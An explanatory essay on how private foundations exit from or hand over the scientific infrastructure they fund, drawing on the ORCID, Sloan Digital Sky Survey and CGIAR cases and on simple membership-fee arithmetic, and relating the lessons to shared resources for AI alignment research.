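# How foundations hand over the scientific infrastructure they fund, and what this means for AI alignment

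## What a foundation hands over when it leaves

Scientific infrastructure consists of resources that many researchers use but none of them owns, such as databases, telescopes, software packages, archives and computing services. Private foundations pay to start many of these resources, and most of those foundations eventually stop paying. Sometimes another organization takes over the funding and users hardly notice, but if nobody does, the resource decays or disappears. This has become a practical problem for AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because it also depends on shared resources that donors started.

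Foundations are a minor source of research money. They and other nonprofits supplied about 15% of the nearly $115 billion spent on basic and applied research at US universities and nonprofit institutes in 2023, according to Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026). Foundations' advantage is their freedom to choose what they fund. Research that crosses disciplines fits badly into government programme categories, as Issues in Science and Technology's *A Vision for the Future of Science Philanthropy* points out, and so does a database that serves geologists, biologists and climate scientists. A foundation can also risk building something nobody uses.

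The same taste for risk explains why foundations leave. Mark Raizen, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin whose funding is mostly philanthropic, told Physics Today that foundations do not fund continuously: "Once you have proven something, it's not high risk anymore." Running costs are another reason to leave. Suppose a foundation has $20 million a year to spend and each year takes on one new resource that costs $1 million a year to run. By the twentieth year it has committed its whole budget and can start nothing more. A few foundations operate equipment such as research ships themselves, but Issues in Science and Technology describes that practice as rather new. Others plan to close. *Foundation Exits* (Behrens and Gordillo, 2019) cites an estimate that 19% of the family foundations founded between 2010 and 2014 intend to spend all their capital, compared with 3% of those founded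 before 1970.

### Costs, exits and handoffs

Grants end, so they suit the one-off cost of building a resource better than the yearly cost of staff, servers and maintenance, which continues for as long as anyone uses it. Dowding, Dunne and colleagues (2026), in *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases*, traced 118 open, community-run databases in palaeontology and neighbouring sciences and found that nearly half went inactive within five years, about the length of a large research grant. (The paper's abstract implies that about 15% lasted 15 years, but its results section implies about 5%.) The timing doesn't prove that each database went inactive because a grant ended, and some of their makers never meant them to last. But it is what one would expect if grants were paying for upkeep.

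A funder exits when it ends its support, whether or not anyone replaces it. A handoff is an exit in which a named successor takes on the cost, the control or both. Funders can soften an exit with a tie-off grant or bridge funding. A tie-off grant is a last grant, larger or longer than usual, that gives the grantee time to find other income. Bridge funding is short-term money that covers a gap between two sources of income. Neither is a handoff, because there may still be no successor when the money runs out.

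For a full handoff, six things have to reach the successor:

- income to meet the running costs
- the staff, or at least what they know
- legal ownership, including the name and the web address
- the code and the data, in a form that somebody else can use
- the power to decide what the resource does next
- the promise of access that users relied on when they built their work on it

A foundation can hand over responsibility for funding infrastructure while keeping control of it. Suppose a foundation has spent $3 million on an online archive of birdsong recordings, which costs $400,000 a year to run. Forty universities agree to cover this by paying $10,000 a year each, but the foundation keeps the web address and the trademark, and its staff still appoint the archive's board. Two years later, the board sells exclusive rights to an app company and ends free downloads. The universities can stop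 paying, but they can't reverse the decision or rebuild the archive elsewhere under its own name.

Suppose instead that the foundation gives the code, the recordings and the name to a new association of researchers, who elect their own board, and ends its grant on the same day. The board has full control of the archive but no money to pay the programmers. They leave within the year, and the next serious fault stays unfixed. In either case, the foundation could announce a successful transition.

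### Four routes

The forty universities were paying membership fees, which are regular payments by organisations that use or value a resource, usually in return for services, rights or a vote. Fees spread the cost and can give the users control, but they are vulnerable to free riding, where an organisation uses a shared resource without paying because others will. If the birdsong recordings stay open to all, any one university can stop paying and lose only its vote.

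A public agency can take over the resource and include the running costs in its budget. Among agricultural databases, those with their own line in the US government's budget have the most stable support, according to *AgBioData consortium recommendations for sustainable genomics and genetics databases for agriculture*. But the agency's mandate must cover the resource, and a later government can reverse the decision.

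A host institution is a university, museum or similar body that employs a project's staff and holds its accounts. Many resources have a host from the beginning, and absorption means that the host also starts to pay for them. This can be the least disruptive route, since the staff need not change offices, but it ties the resource to the host's own plans and finances.

The last route is an endowment, a pool of invested money that pays out only a small share each year so that payments can continue indefinitely. The donor has to give a large sum at the start, but little is needed from anyone afterwards. A term fund costs less, but it only postpones the search for a successor, because its managers plan to spend it to zero over a fixed number of years.

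Some evidence suggests that the source of funding affects whether a database survives. *Sustainable funding for biocuration* reports that 62.3% of the 326 biological databases in a 1997 catalogue were defunct 18 years later, and that the survivors tended to have institutional or direct government funding while the defunct ones relied on grants. Causation may run in both directions, because governments and universities probably adopt databases that already look worth keeping.

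### Five questions to ask of a handoff

1. Who pays the running costs? A pledge to pay for new features leaves this open.
2. Who decides? The answer lies in who appoints the board and who can overrule it, more than in who sits on it.
3. Who owns the code, the data and the name? Each can have a different owner.
4. Who keeps access open? Someone must have both the duty and the means.
5. What happens if the successor fails? A second handoff may have to follow the first.

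The fifth question is easy to neglect once a successor has signed. Strecker, Pampel and colleagues (2023), in *Disappearing repositories*, looked at 191 closed research data repositories and found three that had passed their data to another repository which then closed too. In two cases, the data moved again to a repository that still works, but in the third they found no further transfer.

### Alignment infrastructure

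Alignment infrastructure is the set of shared resources for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Testing software runs an AI model through a series of tasks and records and scores its behaviour, so research groups do not each have to write their own software. Test collections supply the tasks and a way of marking them. A collection might put a model in situations where it would benefit from lying to its user. Some services let researchers outside the large companies read and alter the numbers inside a model while it runs, which takes expensive chips. Researchers use discussion sites to post early results and criticise one another's, and newcomers can read the arguments of earlier years there.

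Different kinds of alignment infrastructure need different upkeep. A discussion site needs moderators, and testing software needs programmers to adapt it to each new model. A test collection loses its value once models pass nearly every task, so maintaining it consists largely of writing new tasks, which is hard to distinguish from building it. Biology has long had public agencies whose mandate covers its data, and one of them might take over a gene database. For alignment, a similar agency may not exist, or may be slow or short of money.

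### What research on exits has found

The research literature on foundation exits is small and mostly concerns social programmes. *When Shift Happens* (Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, 2025) presents a framework for leaving responsibly. The three work on evaluation and learning at US foundations, and they derived the framework from earlier literature, focus groups, interviews with foundation staff and nonprofit leaders, and their own experience.

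*When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, 2026) summarises seven elements of a good exit. A funder should think about how it will leave before it enters, write an exit plan with a timeline, communicate clearly and often, and build fair relationships with grantees. It should help grantees to sustain themselves, reducing its support over at least a year where it can. It should also prepare its own staff and systems for the exit, and afterwards record and share what it learned. In one such exit, the Skillman Foundation in Detroit, where Bell works, reduced its grants in steps over three years. It gave more money to the organisations that stood to lose most, and a separate sum for needs such as fundraising and planning.

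All this advice is sensible, but nobody has tested it against outcomes. Vazquez told Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders, that it is hard to say whether an exit succeeded, because funders rarely measure the effects in later years.

Behrens and Gordillo, of the Johnson Center for Philanthropy in Michigan, prepared their study for the S.D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation. Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation that has itself spent down, hosts a copy. The researchers invited 134 foundations and 273 nonprofits, all members of one association, to take a survey. Seventeen foundations and 26 nonprofits completed it, and six respondents gave interviews.

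Foundations and nonprofits gave very different accounts of exits. Of the foundations that had exited, 64% said they had helped grantees build up their organisations, for example by training them to raise money, but only one nonprofit (6%) reported such help. Nearly 90% of the foundations with an exit plan said that nonprofits had contributed to it, but no nonprofit remembered doing so. Foundations most often reported giving two or three years' notice, while nonprofits most often reported getting a year or less. Although nearly 70% of the nonprofits said they had not depended on the funder, nearly 80% said its exit had hurt their work.

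The survey did not pair each funder with its own grantees, so the two groups were partly describing different exits. The sample is also small, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Behrens and Gordillo acknowledge these limits. Still, the gaps are wide enough that a funder's account of a smooth exit is weak evidence on its own.

Much of the other research also covers only the funders' side. *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives* (Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman, 2017) draws on interviews with 30 leaders from 17 foundations, and only a handful of them had been through a complete exit from the kind of local programme under study. *Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy* (Le Cornu, Gruby and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 47 people, mainly programme officers, about 36 funders of ocean conservation. It distinguishes exits planned from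 the outset, exits that emerge as priorities or results change, and exits forced by something outside the funder's control, such as a market crash or the death of a trustee. Some funders whose grants had simply expired did not think of this as an exit. That matters for infrastructure, because a grant can run out on schedule while the servers still need paying for.

The finding about operating money probably applies to a database or a telescope too. Foundations and nonprofits agreed in the 2019 study that general operating support, money that a grantee may spend on anything including salaries and rent, was the hardest to replace. The running costs of a database or a telescope are the kind of expense this money covers. Early notice should also be valuable, since a public agency or a university needs time to find room in its budget.

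Other findings apply less well to scientific infrastructure. More than 60% of the surveyed nonprofits cut or ended programmes after losing a funder. A charity can often serve fewer people for less money, whereas an online archive costs nearly as much to run with half as many visitors. But data and software, unlike a youth club, can outlive the organisation that made them if somebody keeps a copy.

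The 191 repository closures that Strecker and colleagues studied are a closer comparison. The study found a reason for only 71 of them. Funding cuts accounted for 27, while 37 closed because the parent organisation was reorganising or because someone judged their mission complete. So secure funding is not enough if whoever provides it can lose interest. Of all 191 repositories, 84 had passed their data to another repository, and 90 neither named a successor nor kept even limited access open.

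### Rules for surviving a handoff

Organisations that run shared services for scholars have tried to prepare for this. The Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure are voluntary rules on governance, money, and "insurance". They were first published in 2015 and are now in a second version, POSI (2025).

The central rule on money is that time-limited funds should pay only for time-limited work. A foundation's grant may pay for a new search tool, for example, but not for the person who keeps the service online. If an organisation follows this rule, the end of a grant stops a project but not the service. Adopters should also aim for a surplus and have a written policy for holding enough reserves to close in an orderly way or move to a successor. Their income should come from services such as membership or consulting, not from selling the data.

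The insurance rules are there in case the organisation fails anyway. It should publish its code under an open-source licence, make its data as open as privacy and security allow, and deposit copies of both in at least one outside archive. It should not use patents to stop others from rebuilding the service. A "living will" sets out how assets, data and staff would pass to a successor, and which successors would be acceptable. In POSI (2015), this applied to an organisation winding down. The adopters have since extended it to any transfer, planned or not, as they explain in the notes to *Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure* (2025). They also dropped the idea that staff should have direct incentives to finish the job and close, because they knew of no organisation that had such incentives.

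*What's the point of having open scholarly infrastructures* (Eve, 2023) reduces the whole list to one test, which is whether a competent outsider could rebuild the service from its published parts. An organisation can follow every rule and still fail if its open code is too badly documented for anyone else to run, or if its data licence forbids uses that a successor would need. Eve, who works at Crossref, a membership body that maintains links between scholarly publications, wrote that no one had yet tried the test on any of the key scholarly services, and called for a funder to pay for a trial.

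A cyberattack on the natural history museum in Berlin cut researchers off from a large database of plankton fossils. Dowding and colleagues report that copies held elsewhere, including one in a public archive, are helping to restore it. This is good evidence for keeping copies of data elsewhere, but weaker evidence on whether strangers could take over the software and the curation, which had depended on one expert with intermittent funding.

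Following the Principles also doesn't secure funding. Reserves give an organisation time, and open code makes starting again cheaper, but a successor still has to pay the running costs from the first month. Openness is itself a problem for some alignment resources. If a developer trains a model on the answers to a test, the test no longer measures much, so the maintainers may have good reason to keep some tasks private. POSI allows this if the organisation has a clear policy on what happens to sensitive data in a transfer. The private tasks then need a named recipient, because an outsider can't rebuild them from public copies.

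## ORCID and the Sloan Digital Sky Survey: members pay fees

Membership fees can support a resource for decades, but a new resource has few members, so somebody else has to pay while the membership grows. ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifier, opened in 2012 and did not cover its costs until 2019. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which maps the sky with telescopes in New Mexico and Chile, gets most of its money from universities, but the foundation that began supporting it in 1992 was still making large grants thirty years later.

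### What ORCID's members pay for

Many researchers share a name, and some publish under several versions of their own, so the name on a paper doesn't reliably identify its author. The information company Thomson Reuters had built a system of identifiers to deal with this, but researchers were reluctant to let a company control their identity. *ORCID's First Decade* (2022), a history commissioned by ORCID, describes how David Kochalko of Thomson Reuters and Howard Ratner of Nature Publishing Group brought publishers, universities, libraries and funders together to found ORCID as an independent nonprofit in 2010. Thomson Reuters licensed its code to ORCID permanently and without royalties, which let ORCID publish the software as open source.

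Researchers register free and never pay. The income comes from organisations, which pay a yearly fee to connect their own systems to the registry. The exchange has four steps:

1. A researcher registers and chooses which parts of the record are public.
2. A member organisation, such as a journal publisher, asks the researcher to log in to ORCID and give it permission. Logging in shows that the identifier belongs to that person, which typing it into a form would not.
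3. The member's system can now write to the record. A publisher adds a new article, for example, or a university confirms a job.
4. Other systems read the entry, so the researcher need not type it again in the next grant application.

Anyone can read the public parts of a record, but only members can write to it. Free registration also benefits members, because a registry with few researchers would be of little use to them.

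Organisations can also join through a consortium, a group of nonprofits that is usually national and normally has at least five members. The consortium pays a reduced fee per member and in return takes over much of the support work from ORCID. The Australian consortium, which started in 2016, employs a technical specialist to answer members' questions. Each member pays a consortium fee for this on top of its ORCID fee.

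ORCID came upon this model partly by accident. Early on it needed cash for recruiting, so it offered three years' membership for the price of two, paid in advance. Groups of universities in Spain and Denmark took up the offer together. In the United States, regional library groups at first joined mainly to get a lower price and gave ORCID little help with the work. In 2018 they formed a single consortium with its own support staff. By 2022 it had more than 150 members, and there were 25 national consortia. The Dutch consortium funds itself, but the Italian government pays for Italy's, so ORCID's fee income includes some public money.

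### From loans to fees

ORCID's first funding was $245,000 in sponsorships from 44 organisations. In February 2011 the Mellon Foundation added $45,000, which paid for a consultant to model costs and income over the ten years from 2012. The board later abandoned the resulting plan, which had separate fees for universities, publishers and government agencies. Some organisations, such as France's national research centre, are all three.

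ORCID's largest early sum was $2.1 million in loans, made in three rounds between 2011 and 2013. *The Global Participation Fund* (Tembo, 2022) lists 17 lenders, nearly all publishers or publishers' organisations, and gives the terms as ten years at 2.75% interest. The lenders were also likely members, and ORCID needed them to ask authors for an identifier with each paper submitted. Grants paid for particular jobs. One from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for the technical team that launched the registry, and one from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation in 2013 helped nine organisations connect their systems to ORCID and show others how it worked.

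The founders had expected the loans to last until fees covered the costs. But ORCID was expanding worldwide, and its expenses remained higher than its income. In 2014, after a financial audit, the NSF cancelled a grant it had already approved. ORCID had hired people for the project and had to let one go. Then the Helmsley Charitable Trust, a US foundation, called to ask how it could help. Laure Haak, ORCID's executive director at the time, never learned who had suggested the call.

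Helmsley gave ORCID $3 million in April 2015 to spend over 18 months. Haak had asked for money to promote ORCID in more countries, and most of the new posts were for recruiting and supporting members. ORCID hired a membership director, a communications director and regional directors for Europe, Asia-Pacific, Latin America, and Africa and the Middle East. Its staff grew from eight in 2014 to 21 by the end of 2015. The regional staff ran workshops and helped national consortia form.

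If ORCID had spent the $3 million on its servers and existing salaries, it would probably have faced the same shortfall when the money ran out. The new staff were also a yearly cost, so the grant did not strictly follow the POSI rule that time-limited money should pay only for time-limited work, but their job was to bring in the fees that would later pay their salaries. A second Helmsley grant, of $1.84 million over another 18 months, had wider aims. *ORCID Awarded More Than $1.8 Million in Additional Funding by Helmsley Foundation* (Price, 2016) lists reliability, security and privacy among them, alongside engagement, training and financial sustainability.

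ORCID had just over 550 members when that second grant began in October 2016 and more than 1,000 by the end of 2018 (Price, 2019, *ORCID Releases 2018 Annual Report*). The history calls the effect of the Helmsley money transformational, which is plausible, but ORCID commissioned the history partly to celebrate its founders. The Spanish and Danish groups had joined in 2014, before the first grant, and as more publishers and funders used the identifiers, others had more reason to join, so nobody can say how many members ORCID would have gained without the money.

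The second grant should have run out in the spring of 2018. ORCID broke even in 2019, nearly seven years after the registry opened, and made a surplus in each of the next two years. Breaking even took about $7.2 million in sponsorships, grants and loans, not counting the NSF and Sloan grants, whose size the history does not give.

ORCID was repaying its loans in May 2022, but ten lenders agreed to forgo all or part of what it owed them, as NISO's *ORCID Announces Launch of new Global Participation Program* (2022) reports. ORCID put the money, just under $1 million, into a fund that makes small grants, mostly in poorer countries, to groups that promote the registry or connect software to it. Four more lenders did the same in 2025, and the fund totals just under $1.5 million, according to ORCID's page about them. That suggests ORCID repaid about $600,000 of the original $2.1 million. The page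 gives no date for the final repayment, but the last loans should have fallen due in 2023, so some debt was apparently still outstanding two years later.

When ORCID announced its annual report for 2025, it said its finances were the strongest in its history and reported 125 new organisations. The announcement gives no figures for income or reserves. Still, ORCID has operated for several years without a rescue, and none of the foundations that helped start it has to pay for its upkeep.

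### What members want and what researchers want

The members took over control of ORCID along with its costs. The first board chose its own successors, but member organisations have elected the board since 2016. Researchers supply the records but pay nothing, so they have less influence over ORCID than the universities that employ them.

The interests of researchers and their universities can conflict. Salvatore Mele, a founding board member from the physics laboratory CERN, gives the example of a researcher who has written a couple of weak papers and would rather leave them off the record. The university wants a complete list of its publications because it uses them to measure its output. Researchers may then see ORCID as a way for their employers to track them. ORCID responded by letting researchers decide what goes on the record.

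ORCID learned some of this by trial and error. At first it let universities create identifiers for their staff, which seemed a quick way to fill the registry. MIT did so for all its researchers, but many never noticed and later created a second identifier when they submitted a paper, which defeated the purpose of the registry. By late 2015 ORCID had universities invite researchers to register themselves instead. It also reserved one board seat for a researcher in 2016 and a second in 2017, which still left researchers without a majority, and set up an advisory council of researchers in 2021.

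The organisations that backed ORCID also limited its scope. Some founders wanted an open database of everything each researcher had produced. Amy Brand, another founding board member, recalls that the prevailing view was against this, because ORCID might have competed with companies that sold such data. A foundation paying for everything might have chosen the larger database, but it would have had to keep paying for it.

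If ORCID failed, a successor could reuse its open-source code and a copy of its public records. It would also need the entries researchers have marked as private and the permissions they have given particular organisations to write to their records. Taking these over would require ORCID's cooperation and the researchers' trust.

### Shares in a sky survey

ORCID's members pay for a service they use every day, while members of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS) pay to see data early. The survey runs in phases of roughly five years, and an institution that buys a share in a phase can use the new data straight away. After about a year, the survey releases the data to everyone, free and without restrictions. The twentieth public release came in September 2026 (Williams, 2026, *The 20th Data Release (DR 20) of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey*).

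The fifth phase should end in 2027, and the survey is already selling shares in its successor, provisionally called After Sloan-V. A full share costs $1.25 million, according to SDSS's *After Sloan-V (AS5) Joining Document* (2026), and covers every scientist at the institution. An institution that can't afford this can buy single places at $250,000, each normally covering one scientist and one postdoctoral researcher. An institution with three places gets a vote on the council that represents the members. A place cost $230,000 in the fifth phase and $210,000 in the fourth, according to an earlier joining document on the SDSS-III website.

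The price also depends on when an institution pays. A full share cost $781,250 until mid-August 2026 and costs $961,538 until mid-February 2027. Early buyers take a risk, since they get back only part of whatever money is left if the project collapses before observations start. Their money pays for preparation and helps with other fundraising. SDSS (2026) tells prospective early buyers that their support will be an asset in talks with government agencies and foundations.

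Latecomers also get a discount. SDSS (2026) offered institutions that joined both the fifth phase and its successor a full share in the fifth phase for $450,000, instead of $1.15 million. The survey said it wanted to pay for workshops and student travel and to attract new institutions. The lower price also makes sense because most of the fifth phase's data had already been collected, and much of it was public. An institution that misses a payment typically loses its rights to data taken after the due date, so the survey can enforce the fee without going to court.

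### A foundation that stayed

The Sloan Foundation made its first grant to the survey in 1992. It has paid 20–25% of the costs in each phase, and universities have paid most of the rest, according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *A Science Philanthropy Success Story*. The figures for particular phases are a little higher. The foundation gave $8 million of the $25 million that the astronomers first asked for (32%), although the telescope then cost more than planned. For the fifth phase it gave $16 million towards an estimated $60 million (27%), according to Inside Philanthropy's *In a New Golden Age of Astronomy, Millions to Map the Universe* (2017). In 2022 it added $6 million to complete the instruments and extend the observations, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Astrophysical Research Consortium* (2022).

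So the foundation shared the running costs for some thirty years without leaving, but it reviewed its support before each phase. The proposal for the fifth phase was nearly 200 pages long and received twelve outside reviews, and the foundation could have declined it. It is unclear whether the foundation will support the next phase. Its audited accounts for 2025 (Sloan Foundation, 2026) show a single grant of $90,000 to the consortium of universities that manages the survey, and nothing still owed to it at the end of the year. That could be the start of an exit or only a gap between phases.

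A minority funder can still have a lot of influence. Michael Blanton, who directed the fourth phase, credits the foundation with making open data a requirement rather than just a desirable goal. Members have a reason to resist this, because a share is worth more the longer they keep the data to themselves. The foundation has no astronomers of its own, so it gains nothing from delay. If it left, someone else would have to defend the release date.

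The foundation's name has brought benefits, but it also makes other donors hesitate to support a project that seems to belong to Sloan. Evan Michelson, who oversaw the grants, advises foundations that lend their name to a project to either stay for the long term or accept a new name when they leave.

### How many members are enough

The basic sum is simple. Let C be the yearly running cost that fees have to cover, and f the average fee. The number of members needed is

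N = C / f

A resource that costs $1.2 million a year and charges members an average of $6,000 a year needs 200 members to cover its costs. That average has to account for discounts. ORCID takes 80% off its consortium fee for members in low-income countries, so five of them together pay as much as one member at the full consortium rate.

Some members leave every year, and it costs money to replace them. If a fraction d leaves each year and each new recruit takes r dollars of staff time, then

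N = C / (f − d × r)

With 8% leaving and $5,000 spent on each recruit, the resource needs 215 members, of whom it has to replace about 17 a year.

Getting to that point takes longer than one would expect from the formula. If the same resource starts with no members and spends $250,000 a year to recruit 50 new ones annually, its total cost is $1.45 million a year.

| Year | Members | Fee income | Shortfall |
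|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $300,000 | $1,150,000 |
| 2 | 96 | $576,000 | $874,000 |
| 3 | 138 | $828,000 | $622,000 |
| 4 | 177 | $1,062,000 | $388,000 |
| 5 | 213 | $1,278,000 | $172,000 |
| 6 | 246 | $1,476,000 | none |

In 2015, ORCID faced a choice between two ways of using a founding funder's money. Supporting ORCID for five years while it recruited paying members would take about $3.2 million. The same sum would pay the running costs alone for two years and eight months, and at the end there would be no members.

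The result is very sensitive to drop-out. If 20% of the members left each year instead of 8%, the resource would not break even until the sixteenth year, because it would lose nearly as many members as it gained. Long commitments reduce drop-out. An institution that joins the sky survey signs up for a whole phase, and ORCID's early offer of three years for the price of two had a similar effect.

The Sloan Foundation contributed $16 million to the fifth phase of the sky survey, leaving $44 million of the estimated cost to raise. Raising that from members would take 39 full shares at $1.15 million each, compared with 53 if the foundation had contributed nothing. The number actually needed was lower, since SDSS also credits the NSF and the Heising-Simons Foundation, another private funder, with supporting this phase.

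The formula also shows why a small field has difficulty with fees. If only twenty organisations would use the $1.2 million resource and can afford to support it, each has to pay $60,000, and losing one member cuts income by 5%. Alignment research is probably closer to this position than astronomy or academic publishing.

### Why members keep paying

An organisation may value a resource highly and still not pay for it. Suppose the birdsong archive described earlier, which forty universities support with $10,000 a year each, is worth $100,000 a year to each of them. Suppose also that one university's fee raises the archive's chance of surviving the year by one percentage point. That university gets about $1,000 of expected benefit for its $10,000, so its finance office has a good reason to cancel. If all forty cancel, they save $400,000 a year but lose $4 million a year in value.

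More generally, an organisation that considers only its own interest will pay if

f < b + p × v

where v is what the resource is worth to it, p is the amount by which its own fee raises the chance of survival, and b is the value of whatever only payers receive. When there are many members, p is close to zero, so b has to justify most of the fee. If the archive gave its members a service worth $12,000 a year that nobody else could get, each university would do better to pay whatever the others did.

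Both ORCID and the sky survey give members a benefit while keeping the resource largely open. A university that leaves ORCID can still read public records, and its researchers keep their identifiers, but its own systems can no longer update their records. An astronomer whose university leaves the sky survey can still use all the public data, but loses any say in what the telescopes observe next and has to wait about a year for the newest data. That wait can matter a great deal, because credit in astronomy goes to whoever publishes first.

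Voluntary schemes, such as the one that helps support the preprint server arXiv, have to rely more on goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduced the problem another way, by putting libraries' dues into an endowment.

A university outside ORCID can still free ride, because it benefits when publishers add articles to its researchers' records. The sky survey allows free riding by design. The Science Philanthropy Alliance reports that scientists with no formal connection to the survey wrote 80% of the papers that used its data. For a foundation that wants to advance astronomy, this is a success, and universities still bought shares in the next phase.

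Exclusion does the most harm to those who can't afford the fee. Individual researchers in nearly every country have registered with ORCID, but few organisations in much of the Global South have joined. ORCID has responded with the discounts and the grants fund. ORCID's *Board Meeting Summary* (2025) records that in December 2025 the board also approved a way for very small organisations, such as publishers of a single journal, to take part through shared networks. These measures all lower the average fee or add to ORCID's work, so other members have to make up the difference.

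Another weakness of the sky survey is that it depends on institutions that want new observations to fund its archive, since anyone can use the older data without buying a share. The plan for the next phase allows up to a year after the last observation for processing and archiving, and then the phase ends. If a later phase failed to attract enough members, the telescopes could stop, but someone would still need to pay for the archive.

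## CGIAR: governments take over crop research institutes

The Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up four institutes to breed better food crops for poor countries. The institutes count as scientific infrastructure because plant breeders all over the world use their seed collections and experimental varieties. The farmers who stood to gain most from the institutes' research in the 1960s could not pay membership fees, as universities can. When the institutes became too expensive for the two foundations, the foundations turned to governments. In 1971 they helped to create the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, now known as CGIAR, and governments have paid most of the cost ever since.

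### Two foundations and four institutes

The Rockefeller Foundation had run a crop programme in Mexico since 1943. Its wheat breeders, led by Norman Borlaug, produced short, high-yielding varieties that helped double Mexico's wheat yields within seven years. George Harrar, who had led the programme before moving to the foundation's New York office, wanted to do the same for rice.

Under his first plan, the foundation would pay to build a rice institute, then hand over its running costs to the rice-growing countries of Asia. Those countries weren't interested, according to *The CGIAR at 40* (Özgediz, 2012), a history that CGIAR commissioned from a long-serving member of its secretariat. Harrar happened to take the same commuter train as Forest Hill, a vice president of the Ford Foundation, who offered to share the cost. The two foundations later founded three more institutes.

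| Institute | Founded | Who paid to build it | Who paid the running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice institute, Philippines | 1960 | Ford | Rockefeller |
| Maize and wheat institute, Mexico | 1966 | Rockefeller | Both |
| Tropical agriculture institute, Nigeria | 1967 | Ford | Both |
| Tropical agriculture centre, Colombia | 1967 | Rockefeller | Rockefeller, joined by Ford in 1969 |

By 1971 each foundation was paying $3 million a year, which left a gap of $4 million in the four institutes' core budgets of $10 million. The institutes' planners expected those budgets to reach $16 million by 1975, so the gap would have grown to $10 million if the foundations had kept paying the same amount. *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) gives a higher total of $14.8 million for 1970, probably because it includes more than the core budgets.

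### A club of donors

In the spring of 1969 the Rockefeller Foundation invited the heads of aid agencies and development banks to its villa in Bellagio, Italy, to discuss farming in poor countries. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, suggested a consortium to raise money for new farm technology. John Hannah, who ran USAID, the US government's aid agency, said his government would consider paying up to 25% of whatever the group raised.

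That October McNamara wrote to the heads of two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the UN Development Programme. He warned that the needs of the four institutes were growing beyond the foundations' means. He proposed that the World Bank and the two agencies organise long-term funding, mainly from governments and foundations. The three organisations would leave the design and management of research to others.

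Three more "Bellagio" meetings followed, the last in New York. Specialists identified research priorities, and in April 1970 the agency heads agreed on the outline of the new group. In December they discussed five studies of possible new research, four of which the foundations had prepared. Rural 21's *Moving towards One CGIAR* (2021) credits the Rockefeller Foundation with proposing the network, while Özgediz gives McNamara the leading role. Either way, the foundations spent two years working with their successors before the group first met.

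Governments preferred the name "consultative group" to "consortium" because it implied a looser commitment. At its first meeting in May 1971, the group had 17 members: eight governments, a Canadian public research funder, three foundations, two regional development banks, and the three sponsors (the World Bank and the two UN agencies).

The World Bank supplied the chair and the secretariat. FAO supplied the staff for a committee of scientists who advised on what to fund. Half of these scientists came from developing countries. The institutes remained independent legal bodies with their own international boards, so no donor could take one over. CGIAR was not a legal entity and made all its decisions by consensus.

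CGIAR also had no common fund and no quotas. Each member chose which institutes to support and how much to give them, so a government could pay for rice research in Asia and ignore cassava research in Africa. This made joining easy, but an institute could do exactly what the scientific committee recommended and still run short of money.

The World Bank solved this for some years by acting as a balancing donor. Suppose the committee recommends $10 million for each of two institutes, and the other donors give $10 million to the first and $7 million to the second. The Bank would then give $3 million to the second, so that both could carry out their plans. In the 1990s the Bank began to match other donors' gifts instead. If it split the same $3 million in proportion to those gifts, the first institute would get about $11.8 million in total and the second about $8.2 million.

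The seed remained available after the funders changed. In the 1990s the institutes placed their collections under the auspices of an FAO commission, and an international treaty now governs how they share the seed. Between January 2007 and July 2008 they sent out about 550,000 samples, some 80% of them to developing countries and countries in transition.

### The foundations' shrinking share

The foundations kept funding the institutes after governments joined. Alston and colleagues calculate that in 1972 Ford supplied 29% of CGIAR's funding and Rockefeller 17%. The Kresge Foundation made a single gift worth another 3%, so American foundations still provided nearly half the money. Total funding that year was about $21 million, so Ford and Rockefeller together must have paid nearly $10 million, well above the $6 million a year they had paid before.

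The foundations then cut back quickly. From 1971 to 1980 they gave a combined $44.4 million, about a tenth of what the ten largest donors gave. In the 1980s neither was among the top ten. Total funding reached $141 million in 1980, when there were 13 institutes, and $305 million in 1990. The foundations' original $6 million a year would have covered about 4% of the 1980 budget.

The handoff brought in far more money than the foundations could have provided. Another foundation, the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, was still able to join later. It began to contribute in 2004, was the largest donor in 2011 and supplied 12% of total funding in 2017.

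### Why governments paid

By 1971, when governments joined, the institutes had results to show. The institute in the Philippines released its first short, high-yielding rice in 1966, and farmers across Asia soon planted it. Pakistan's wheat harvest grew by about 80% between 1966 and 1971. Borlaug won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970. Asian governments had declined to support a rice institute before it had bred anything. The results may have made the difference, but so may money, because Harrar's plan had relied on poor countries, while most of the governments that joined were rich ones with aid budgets.

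Governments also took on institutes that had achieved very little. The one in Nigeria had started its research only in 1970. Between 1972 and 1975 the group added seven more organisations, some of which it had to create. Donors seem to have trusted the model after seeing it work twice, without requiring results from each institute.

Good results have not been enough to keep donors paying, either. Alston and colleagues reviewed the published estimates and found that CGIAR research typically returned about $10 in benefits for every dollar spent. But CGIAR's funding fell by 22% after inflation between 2014 and 2017.

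Another explanation is that governments already recognised the need. Nobody at Bellagio had to be persuaded that hunger mattered, and aid agencies already had money for farming. The record supports this, but support depended on what donors themselves saw as a need. By the late 1980s many of them cared more about the environment, and they decided to add forestry before the scientific committee had finished studying whether to do so. The share of spending that went to raising farm productivity fell from 70% in the mid-1970s to 34% in the early 2000s. The new institutes brought in less new money than their supporters expected, and funding for the older ones fell in real terms for several years.

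Governments may also have paid because an official body with money was willing to lead. Hannah's offer that the United States would pay a quarter of the total was a good way to discourage free riding, because every $3 from other donors would bring in another $1. A fixed American gift would have given them no such reason to pay more. The open-ended offer alarmed one USAID budget officer, who asked a colleague, Dana Dalrymple, whether he would settle for a ceiling of $50 million a year.

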